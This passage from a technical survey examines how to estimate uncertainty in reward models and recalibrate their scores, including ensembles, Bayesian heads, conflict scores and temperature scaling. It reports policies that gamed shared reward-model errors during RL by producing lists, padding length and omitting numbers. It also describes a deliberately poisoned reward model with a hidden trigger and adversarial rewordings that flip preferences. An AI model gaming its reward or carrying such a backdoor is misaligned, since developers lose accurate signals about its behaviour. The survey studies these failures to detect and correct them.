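The training loss has two extra penalties. One discourages each head from moving far from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from each other. The other is proportional to (r_chosen + r_rejected)² and keeps scores centred on zero. Centring matters because Bradley–Terry training lets each head add its own constant to all its scores, which can make u large even when the heads agree on the margin. For example, if three heads score a pair of answers at 3 and 1, 13 and 11, and −7 and −9, they all give a margin of 2, but u is 10 for both answers. *RewardUQ* calls the centring penalty crucial, though the best settings it found turn the penalty off for three of the ten base models.

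The second method lets the members differ in how they represent a text as well as in how they score it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's large weight matrices, adds to each the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin ones. *RewardUQ* trains eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head, and computes r and u with the same formulas as the first method.

The third method needs no separate reward model. If developers train a policy directly on preferences, its probabilities imply a reward,

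r = λ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x),

where π_ref is the policy before this training and λ is a constant. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. With λ = 0.1, an answer that training made 1,000 times more likely gains 0.69 in reward. To get several rewards from one policy, *RewardUQ* uses dropout, which sets a random part of the last hidden state to zero. It repeats this 20 times with different random choices and takes the standard deviation of the 20 rewards as u. Everything before the last layer stays fixed, so a misreading of the text earlier in the network affects all 20 rewards alike.

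### The Bayesian linear head

The fourth method computes u from a formula instead of from disagreement. It uses a single linear head, r = θᵀz, where z is the hidden state and θ the weights. Before training, it treats the weights as normally distributed around zero. After training, it approximates the range of weights that are still plausible by another normal distribution, centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹:

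H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The sum runs over all training pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ now sets how tightly the weights cluster around zero before training. H is large along directions in hidden-state space in which the two answers in training pairs often differed, and close to λ along directions in which they never did.

To see how directions that training rarely covered get wide intervals, suppose hidden states consist of only three numbers. The answers differ by 1 in the first number in 10,000 training pairs, by 1 in the second number in four pairs, and never in the third. With λ = 0.1, the diagonal of H is 10,000.1, 4.1 and 0.1, and its other entries are zero. An answer with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere has a u of 1/√10,000.1 ≈ 0.01. If the 1 is in the second place instead, u is 0.49, and if it is in the third, u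 is 3.16.

An ensemble of linear heads measures something similar. Ordinary gradient descent changes a head's weights only along directions in which training pairs differed. In all other directions, each head keeps its random starting values, so the heads disagree.

The full Bayesian formula multiplies each pair's contribution to H by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability for that pair. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving this factor out to save computation. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the shortcut makes u at most half of what the full formula would give in well-covered directions. The absolute width of these intervals therefore means little until someone checks it against labels.

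H contains only differences between answers, so whatever two answers about Welsh tax law share cancels out. If "Welsh" were the third number in the example, both answers would have a u of at least 3.16, and their intervals would almost certainly overlap. But the uncertainty of the margin, computed from z_a − z_b, could be as low as 0.01 if the answers differ only in the first number. The margin calculation relies on the assumption that politeness, for example, counts as much on a rare subject as on common ones, so the wider intervals for the individual answers seem safer.

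Rarity here means rarity in the base model's hidden states, so if the model represents an unusual dilemma almost the same way as a common one, the interval will be narrow even if people would judge the two quite differently.

### How the four methods compare

*RewardUQ* trained all four on three preference data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. It started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computing power, so their tests stopped at 4 billion parameters.

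A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all comparisons in which the prediction is confident and wrong. For example, suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons, 600 of them confidently, and wrong on 200, 50 of them confidently. Its confident false rate is 5% and its confident true rate 60%. Both rates matter, because a model with enormous intervals never makes a confident mistake and is also never any use. *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score,

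CT / (A + 0.2 · (1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2 · A),

where CT and CF are the confident true and confident false rates and A is the accuracy. The example model scores 0.58.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest data set. The starting model mattered more than the method. The small heads and the Bayesian head can't change the hidden states they receive, and they did much better on the Skywork models than on the general ones. Adapters and dropout did better than these heads on general models. Many earlier studies had started from general models and could probably have improved their results by switching starting models. Part of the Skywork models' advantage must come from their 26 million extra preference pairs, which H does not include. The Bayesian head can therefore assign high uncertainty to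 a direction even though the starting model had plenty of relevant training.

Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.1 for all methods. The error of the probability bounds was typically below 0.04, but that measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds easily get a low error.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models, but its detailed results are less clear-cut. Larger models made fewer confident mistakes, although the confident false rate fell more slowly than the confident true rate rose. Confident mistakes may still have made up a growing share of the larger models' remaining mistakes, and the score penalises a higher share. In the calibration diagrams, the small models, rather than the large ones, were slightly overconfident when they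 were certain.

*RewardUQ* averages its results over RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and doesn't test rare groups separately. As with ECE, a failure on rare comparisons would hardly change the averages. The experiments show which methods give useful intervals on a standard benchmark, but not whether the intervals widen on rare comparisons, where this matters most.

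### Ensemble members that share a mistake

Disagreement between models reveals an error only if the models make different errors. Suppose people are split evenly between two answers, and two reward models predict a 90% and a 70% chance that a person prefers the first. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Of that average, 0.09 is the squared error of their mean prediction, 80%, and only 0.01 comes from the spread between the models. Measuring disagreement therefore misses nine-tenths of the error.

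Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found an early sign of this problem. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single language model, giving each member a different randomly initialized last layer and a different random half of the comparisons between summaries. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. But when Gleave and Irving used disagreement among ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

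To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed to know the right probabilities, so they trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from it. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model.

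In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. At each size, the 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed on answers selected for high scores, and models with different pretraining disagreed more than models that shared it. Two models with different pretraining would choose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

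Varying the pretraining made the ensemble better at choosing answers. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the ensembles' errors, but the ensembles' choices also did better when a separate language model was the judge.

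Even separately pretrained models shared errors. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. In another test, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to leave numbers out. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

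Later work supports the idea that the base model is a source of shared errors. Christian and colleagues traced reward models' value biases to their base models, so the members of an ensemble built on one base may well agree about a value conflict for reasons unrelated to preference labels. Yet ensembles that take little compute usually share a base. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten linear heads on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, so the ensemble members differ only in the heads, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

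In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how the visible and invisible parts of the error change with model size. They studied next-token prediction, not reward models. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In the curves they fitted to Qwen models, a model ten times larger has about 24% less disagreement and 47% less invisible error. Disagreement also increased on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, as a signal of unfamiliarity should.

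That is encouraging for ensembles of separately trained models. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested models that shared the first part of their training and were then trained separately. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed. The researchers name LoRA ensembles as a method with this limitation. Adapters and heads for a reward model separate only after pretraining, which is about as late as possible.

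### Intervals checked on held-out labels

Developers can also train one model to predict a range of rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model to output quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of rewards should fall below. It then uses held-out examples to adjust the width of the interval so that it contains the true reward in, say, 90% of cases. The method needs only one model, but it requires numerical ratings and some existing labels to be set aside.

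The basic guarantee holds on average, for cases drawn from the same distribution as the held-out examples. If 2% of cases are rare and the intervals miss the true reward in every one, overall coverage is still 90% as long as it is about 92% for the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for individual inputs, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones as the data grow. There is little reason to assume this for a rare case with hardly any examples. The interval also combines uncertainty from scarce data with variation in people's ratings, which can be wide even on questions with plenty of data. A developer may want to separate the two.

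### Conflict between the policy and the reward model

A different kind of warning comes from comparing the reward model with the policy it is supposed to train. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, sample several answers to a prompt and give each a conflict score:

conflict = | (reward − mean reward) / SD of rewards − (log-probability − mean log-probability) / SD of log-probabilities |.

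The log-probability comes from the policy, and the means and standard deviations are calculated over the answers to the same prompt. If an answer's reward is two standard deviations above the mean and its log-probability is two below, its conflict score is 4. For a whole prompt, Kendall's τ measures how closely the reward model's ranking of the answers matches the policy's.

Conflict can mean that the reward model is correcting the policy, as intended, or that one or both of them are wrong. Liu and colleagues send all the prompts with strong conflict for labelling, without trying to tell these cases apart. They then retrain the reward model on the labels and use it to train the policy.

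In their safety experiment, they trained the policy and the reward model on different categories of harm, with one category in common and some left out of both. On environmental damage, one of the categories left out, the reward model gave a high score to an answer that helped a company hide toxic waste. A second experiment used ordinary helpfulness data. In both experiments, the labels came from an existing reward model or GPT-4o instead of people. For the runs with GPT-4o's labels, the table shows the average score that a separate, better-trained reward model gave the final policy's answers. Lower is better for safety and higher is better for helpfulness.

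| Threshold for selecting prompts | Safety, random choice | Safety, chosen by conflict | Helpfulness, random choice | Helpfulness, chosen by conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Middle | 1.89 | 1.21 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Highest | −1.46 | −3.53 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Without extra labels, the scores were 3.92 for safety and −2.32 for helpfulness. Choosing examples by conflict beat choosing the same number at random in every comparison, with both sources of labels.

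Liu and colleagues also conclude that examples with stronger conflicts are more valuable to label, since results were best at the highest threshold, which selects the fewest examples. But results with randomly chosen examples followed the same trend, improving as the number of examples fell. Random selection doesn't favour strong conflicts, so something else must explain at least part of the trend.

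The conflict score is also sensitive to answer length. Every extra word lowers an answer's log-probability, so a long answer nearly always has a lower one than a short answer. If a reward model favours detailed answers, the score will indicate a conflict on many ordinary prompts. The method also assumes that cases where the two models agree are fairly safe because the starting policy is strong. But if both favour the same fluent falsehood, the score is low. This could become more common in later rounds, because the method replaces the starting policy with one already trained using the reward model.

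### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

A preference may also be unreliable if small changes reverse it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* searched for such reversals in four reward models. It used rewordings that kept the meaning, short evaluative remarks added to the answers, and, for one deliberately poisoned model, a hidden trigger in the prompt. These are the shares of initially correct preferences that it managed to reverse on Anthropic's harmlessness data:

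| Reward model | Rewording | Added remarks | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | not tested |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | not tested |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | not tested |
| Poisoned 7B model | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |

Ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer, because the search targeted the words that most affected the scores and tried up to 15 rounds of changes and up to five sets of remarks.

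The study also used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Before any changes, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the better answer higher in only 28.4% of pairs. Relative to those labels, it was overconfident by at least 21.6 points. (A program assigned the labels by comparing answers with a reference, so some may be wrong.)

To detect reversals, the study uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number ideally stands for one recognisable feature of the text. The researchers trained a small classifier on the differences between two answers' features to separate original pairs from altered pairs whose preference had flipped. For rewordings on the Llama-based model, this classifier had an AUROC of 98.8%, compared with 55.4% for one that used the ordinary hidden states. The evidence for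 the circuit-based vulnerability score is much weaker, because that method also uses the network's internals but has not been tested.

However, the classifier may partly detect the editing itself. Its training data included original pairs and rewordings that reversed the preference, but no rewordings that left the preference intact. GPT-4o wrote the training rewordings. When Claude wrote the test rewordings, the AUROC fell to 89.6% and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. The classifier still performed well above chance, but the drop suggests that it relied partly on GPT-4o's style.

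The study tests two repairs, neither of which retrains the reward model. One suppresses the 200 features that the changes increase most. The other learns a correction to the score from all the features. On the Llama-based model, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the preferences that added remarks had reversed, and 68.7% when the remarks were of a new kind. It kept about 96% of the original correct preferences in both tests. It restored only 20.5% of the preferences reversed by rewording. Suppressing features worked best against the trigger in the poisoned model, where it restored 95.1% of preferences. When that model's answers were reworded, suppression restored 35.4%, hardly more than the 34.8% restored by suppressing 200 random features.

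Rewording is the change most likely to occur naturally, so the weak repair for it is an important limitation. The detector also provides little information about rarity itself, because a reward model can prefer the wrong answer to an unusual question regardless of the wording.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What it needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | One frozen base model | Mistakes in the shared hidden states |
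| Adapters | Training and running several adapters | Mistakes from the shared base or labels |
| Dropout | A policy trained on preferences | Mistakes made before the last layer |
| Bayesian linear head | Hidden states for the training pairs | Unusual cases that the base represents as familiar |
| Separately pretrained models | Several pretraining runs | Mistakes that the same data teach every model |
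| Quantile intervals | Numerical ratings, some held out | Errors in groups too small to affect average coverage |
| Conflict with the policy | Several answers per prompt, with their probabilities | Mistakes that the policy shares |
| Sparse autoencoder | Access to hidden states and examples of reversed preferences | Mistakes that survive rewording |

For a developer with one reward model and its training data, the Bayesian head is probably the best place to start. It needs little computation, and its formula directly accounts for gaps in the data. The energy score needs even less computation, but it was a weak signal in the translation experiments.

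Combining methods helps to the extent that they miss different errors. If two methods each miss half of a reward model's confident mistakes, and do so independently, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same ones, the second method adds nothing. Several methods might all miss the error in the false account of American presidential elections that Anthropic's early reward model preferred. Several reward models with the same base might all score it highly for its polished style, a policy might assign it high probability, and rewording it would leave the number of electors wrong, so someone would have to look up the number to catch the error.

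## Recalibrating scores and retraining on rare cases

With enough labels, a developer can correct a reward model's overconfidence by recalibrating its scores or retraining it. Recalibration shrinks the margins between scores without changing the model itself. Retraining takes more work, but it can also change which answer scores higher.

### One temperature for everything

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, divides every margin by the same positive number T:

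p = σ((r_a − r_b) / T).

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The reward model that produces margins of 2 is right 65% of the time. A margin of ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 would match that accuracy, so T should be 2 / 0.62 ≈ 3.2, which lowers the model's confidence from 88% to 65%.

Real margins vary, so developers search for the T that gives the lowest average loss, −log σ(margin / T), on labelled pairs kept out of training. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature to each of its scoring models on 11,026 preference pairs and tests it on 11,535 others. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), a study of methods for combining many people's labels, uses temperature scaling rather than more flexible corrections because a single number is hard to overfit and because the scaling never changes which option comes first.

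Temperature scaling can't fully correct a reward model that is wrong more often than right, because a positive temperature can't lower the model's confidence in its preferred answer below 50%. The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on uncorrected user complaints preferred the wrong answer in most tests of refusing dangerous requests, so even an infinite temperature would leave it overconfident by 21.5 points on those tests.

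A temperature fitted mostly on common cases may do little to correct overconfidence on rare ones. Suppose every margin is 2, and the model is right on 85% of common pairs and 65% of rare ones, which make up 5% of the data.

| How the developer chooses T | T | Confidence | Error on common pairs | Error on rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 88% | 3 points over | 23 points over |
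| Fit to the ordinary mix | 1.2 | 84% | 1 point under | 19 points over |
| Fit with equal weight on both groups | 1.8 | 75% | 10 points under | 10 points over |
| Fit to rare pairs alone | 3.2 | 65% | 20 points under | None |

The ordinary fit can make overconfidence on rare pairs worse. If the model were right on 92% of common pairs, it would be underconfident there, so the best T would be 0.88, and that overconfidence on rare pairs would grow to 26 points.

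The obvious remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each group. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for Laya, a decision model that already applies different temperatures to different types of question. Questions with 11 or more options needed an additional temperature of 4.2 (95% interval 3.6 to 4.5), while those with three to five options needed one below 1, so any single correction would have moved one of these groups in the wrong direction.

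But a rare group may have too few labels to fit its own temperature. If the model's true accuracy on the group is 65% and the developer has 20 labelled pairs, the model has about a one in eight chance of getting ten or fewer right. The best-fitting temperature is then infinite, and using it would discard all the information in that group's margins.

### Long-tailed versions from image classification

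An image classifier gives each class a score, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. Researchers have adapted this method to long-tailed data in several ways.

Islam and colleagues add a little to the temperature of frequent classes:

T_c = T + 0.1 · f_c,

where f_c is the size of class c divided by the size of the largest class. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, T was 1.12, so the class temperatures ran only from 1.12 to 1.22. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.5% to 3.5%, and the class temperatures lowered it to 2.1%. Accuracy also rose from 34.8% to 35.7%, because dividing the class scores by different numbers can change which one is highest. The factor of 0.1 came from trying different values, so there is no reason to expect it to suit other data.

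*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) learns the temperatures from data. It learns one for each class, and another for each of several equal-sized bins of images with similar confidence. The bins let images of rare classes share a temperature with images of common ones. The paper describes the combined temperature as a geometric mean, which with equal weights would be

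T = √(T_class · T_bin),

though its printed formula doesn't quite reduce to this. Here are its ECE results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The ratio compares the largest class with the smallest.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 10 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 24.8% | 18.0% | 32.8% |
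| One temperature | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Temperatures from class frequency | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Learned class temperatures | 2.6% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Bin temperatures | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Class and bin temperatures | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

A single temperature removed most of the calibration error in every column. Learning a temperature for each class did worse than using a single one on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, where the rarest classes have only a handful of images each. On CIFAR-10 at the same ratio, class temperatures did better alone than combined with the bins. The combined method also raised accuracy there from 63.8% to 70.3%, so it changed many predictions as well as their confidence.

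Both papers describe classifiers as more overconfident about frequent (head) classes, which is why these classes tend to get higher temperatures. As the earlier example of 100 dogs and 100 wolves showed, this finding depends on grouping mistakes by predicted class instead of true class. A correction can use only the predicted class, since the true one is unknown when the classifier is in use. In that example, "dog" predictions need a temperature of 4.8 and "wolf" predictions 1.1. But with 1,000 dogs and 10 wolves, nearly all "dog" predictions are right, and their best temperature is 0.43. A developer who fitted the temperature on that mix would raise confidence that is already far too high on a balanced test.

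Chen and Su address this mismatch with importance weights. They choose a single T to minimise

E_p[w(x) · loss(z / T, y)], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where z is the list of class scores, y the true class, p the long-tailed distribution that supplied the validation images and q the balanced distribution on which the classifier should be calibrated. An image counts for more if it would be more common under q.

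Nobody has the balanced data, so they estimate q by borrowing from common classes. They describe each class by the mean and spread of its images' internal features, treated as normally distributed. For a rare class, they mix in the statistics of the head classes:

μ* = α · μ_tail + (1 − α) · Σ s_k · μ_k,

where s_k is larger for head classes that resemble the rare one. For the rare class "woman", the most similar were "girl" and "boy". They then divide the image's density under the new distribution by its density under the old one and limit the result to between 0.3 and 5. Images from head classes keep a weight of 1.

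On a balanced ImageNet test, this lowered the ECE to 3.5%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary temperature scaling and 10.2% without correction. It worked less well when the images themselves were unfamiliar. A classifier trained on long-tailed handwritten digits had an ECE of 2.3% on photographs of house numbers before correction. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 4.0%, and the importance weights to 4.5%. On deliberately corrupted photographs, the weights lowered the ECE from 58.2% to 39.6%, which is still high.

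The results also depend on α. Chen and Su use 0.998 by default, but 0.995 worked better on their most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, lowering the ECE from 9.8% to 7.0%. On a less unbalanced version, small values made the classifier underconfident. They compared these settings on the balanced test set, but a developer in this situation doesn't have balanced data.

### What has to change for preference pairs

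A comparison between two answers has no rare class, so a reward model needs a temperature that depends on the prompt and both answers, and that stays the same when the answers are swapped. The temperature also has to divide the margin between the scores, not each score separately. Suppose a common answer scores 3 and has a temperature of 1.5, while a rare answer scores 1 and has a temperature of 1. Dividing each score separately gives 2 and 1, so the common answer still leads. Adding 100 to both original scores doesn't change the model's preferences, but dividing them separately then gives 68.7 and 101, which puts the rare answer ahead by 32.3.

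With few rare labels, a developer could fit

log T = c_0 + c_1 · rarity,

where rarity might be the distance from a pair to the nearest training examples. Common cases would largely determine c_0, and the rare labels would have to settle only c_1. The data should also determine the sign of c_1. Copying the rule for images would soften common prompts most, although a reward model could well be more overconfident on rare ones.

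Bin temperatures need little adaptation because they depend only on confidence, but they apply the same correction to a common pair and a rare one with the same margin. Importance weights can also be used if the developer decides how much each group should count. As the table of temperatures shows, equal weights with a single T only split the error between the groups.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these long-tailed methods on a reward model. Thies and colleagues leave methods for correcting miscalibration to future work. The closest evidence is the multicalibration experiment on an AI judge, which corrected the judge's stated confidence and did not use rare groups.

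### When recalibration changes the outcome

A temperature that is the same for all answers to a prompt doesn't change their order, so best-of-n selects the same answer as before. GRPO isn't affected either, because it converts each score into an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD,

using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Dividing the scores by 3.2 divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. (This no longer holds if the developer leaves out the standard deviation, or subtracts the drift penalty from the scores before normalising them.)

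Temperature does matter when the drift penalty is fixed and there is no normalisation. With β = 1 and a margin of 2, training multiplies the better-scored answer's odds by 7.4. Dividing the margin by a temperature of 3.2 reduces that factor to 1.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) mentions other uses, such as routing requests and blocking unsafe ones, that need an extra step to turn reward scores into calibrated probabilities.

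| Use of the scores | One temperature for all prompts | Different temperatures for groups of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No change | No change |
| GRPO with normalised advantages | No change | No change |
| Training with a fixed drift penalty | Same as multiplying β by T | The policy moves less on groups with a higher T |
| Filtering or deferring at a confidence threshold | Same as moving the threshold | Different cases pass |
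| Deferring the 1,000 least confident cases | No change | Different cases go to people |

A developer who tunes β or the threshold by trial and error has in effect already chosen an overall temperature. Setting a separate temperature for each group is more useful, because a single β can't make the policy more cautious only on rare prompts.

Temperatures that depend on the answers are harder to use in training, because the corrected margins may not correspond to any set of scores. Suppose answers a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0, and c is in a rare dialect, so the margins in its comparisons are divided by a temperature of 4. Then a still leads b by 1 and b leads c by 0.25, but a leads c by only 0.5, not the 1.25 that the other two margins add up to. These margins can help decide which comparisons to send to people, but training a policy requires one score per answer.

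Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with its percentile rank among the starting model's answers, estimated from 100 sampled answers per training prompt. They prove that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves this reward unchanged, so overly large margins between the original scores don't affect it. With 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 14 percentage points of the true one, and halving that error would take 400 samples.

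They then reshape the ranks to suit how developers will use the policy. For instance, if users will see the best of four answers, a rank u becomes e^(10u), which emphasises the top of the range. The policy's best-of-four answers then beat the starting model's more often than those from the best existing method did, by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. The answers were judged by a larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

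Using ranks makes the policy immune to exaggerated margins, but it also discards the information that scores were nearly equal. If 100 answers to an unusual question differ in score by a hundredth of a point, their ranks still run from 0 to 1. With unreshaped ranks and β = 0.09, the largest value in the experiments, training multiplies the odds of the top answer over a middling one by about 260. A calibrated margin of 0.01 would multiply them by 1.1. GRPO has a similar weakness because dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges tiny differences.

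### Giving rare groups more weight

Recalibration can't help when the wrong answer wins, so the reward model has to learn something new about those cases. If more labels are out of reach, developers can increase the influence of the ones they have. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which trains language models to extract information from what patients write, gives example i the weight

w_i = 1 / (number of training examples with its rarest category).

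An example whose rarest category appears 10 times gets 100 times the weight of one whose rarest category appears 1,000 times. The system uses a smoother version of this formula and trains a policy directly on preferences, but the same weights would work in a reward model's loss. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models, using human preference data from several sources.

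Extra weight makes a lone label more persuasive without making it more reliable. In the earlier one-pair example, a penalty on large margins held the confidence from a single label to 84%. Multiplying the label's loss by a weight overcomes that restraint:

| Weight on one label | Confidence after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, a new person would agree with one person's label only 58% of the time on average. Reweighting can therefore improve accuracy across a rare group, if the group's labels show a consistent preference, but still increase overconfidence on individual pairs.

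Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights change during training. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO above.) The goal is to make the loss of the worst-off group as low as possible:

minimise over models, maximise over weights: Σ α_g · loss_g,

where the weights α_g add up to 1. After drawing a pair from group g, the algorithm multiplies α_g by e^(η · N · loss / N_g), where η is a step size, N is the number of pairs in the data and N_g is the number in the group. It then rescales all the weights and updates the model, so groups that keep doing badly gain influence.

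Ramesh and colleagues apply this to a policy trained directly on preferences, though they derive it from the loss of a reward model. They also include the group's name or description in the prompt. On survey data about opinions in different countries, they report significantly better results for the worst-performing groups, smaller differences in loss between groups and more accurate probabilities. They warn that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, and explore a compromise between the two.

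The method requires developers to know the groups in advance, and very small groups make it unstable. If 50 of 100,000 pairs belong to a group, the algorithm draws from it once every 2,000 steps on average and then multiplies its loss by 2,000. A large model may also fit all 50 labels perfectly, which brings its training loss for the group close to zero. The algorithm then reduces the group's weight, even if the model does badly on new cases.

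High loss can also come from disagreement among people rather than from overconfidence. If people split 60 to 40, a perfectly calibrated model has an average loss of 0.67. If they split 95 to 5, a model that assigns the popular answer only 70% probability has a loss of 0.40. The worst-group objective would put most of its weight on the contested pairs, where there is nothing left to learn, and little on the pairs where the model is off by 25 points. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss would fix this, but estimating it requires several votes per pair.

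Logit adjustment, another standard remedy for unbalanced classes, has no direct counterpart for preference pairs. It subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's score, so if dogs are 99 times as common as wolves, wolves get a relative bonus of ln 99 ≈ 4.6. In a preference pair, the two classes are "first answer better" and "second answer better", which are equally common when the answers are in random order, so the bonus is zero. A bonus for rare prompts would cancel in the margin because both answers share the prompt. A bonus for rare answers would not cancel, but it would favour every answer in an unusual dialect, good or bad.

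### Training for better probabilities

Some developers change what the reward model predicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model rate each answer from 1 to 9 and uses its probabilities for the nine digits as a distribution over quality. The chance that a beats b is then

P(a beats b) = Σ_s P(a is rated s) · P(b is rated below s).

If a is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and b is equally likely to score 6 or 7, a wins with probability 0.75 and ties with probability 0.25. A wide spread of scores can indicate an uncertain case, as in the distributional models built for disagreement.

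Limiting the ratings to nine values doesn't limit confidence. The paper proves that its training objective keeps pushing the chosen answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. At that point the model is 100% confident, even if the pair had only one label. To anchor the ratings, the researchers also label answers good, normal or bad, and train the model to concentrate its probability on 7–9 for good answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones.

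The reported fall in ECE from 26.7% to 5.2% is relative to a model without any reward training, and the comparison includes no Bradley–Terry model. The test also uses the same three quality levels as the extra training labels. On RewardBench's usual comparisons, adding those labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. The study reports no calibration results for rare groups.

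One of its experiments still indicates that general data can help in a specialised domain, at least when that domain has thousands of labels of its own. The researchers trained a smaller model on 31,000 role-playing examples with quality labels, then added an equal amount of general preference data without such labels. The model's average score on four tests of role-play judgement rose from 65.4% to 70.2%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gained less from the general data, rising from 63.5% to 66.3%.

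Process reward models offer the best evidence that a correction can carry over to harder cases. *Know What You Don't Know* replaces the model's output layer with one that predicts quantiles of the chance that a partial solution will succeed. For the 10% quantile, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the model learns to give a cautious estimate. The training data came from 500 questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A language model wrote several continuations of each partial solution, and the share that reached the right answer was the label.

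The table shows the ECE of the middle prediction for some of the language models that wrote the solutions. AIME problems are harder than those in MATH and were not in the training data.

| Language model | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9% | 9.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8% | 8.6% | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 10.9% | 8.6% | 50.8% | 6.9% |

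The 0.4% is less impressive than the other gains, because the small Llama model solved only 0.4% of AIME problems on a single try, so a prediction of zero would nearly always have been right. Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections typically failed on AIME, since they apply the same correction to all predictions with the same score. The new output layer can also use the network's internal representation of the question and the current step.

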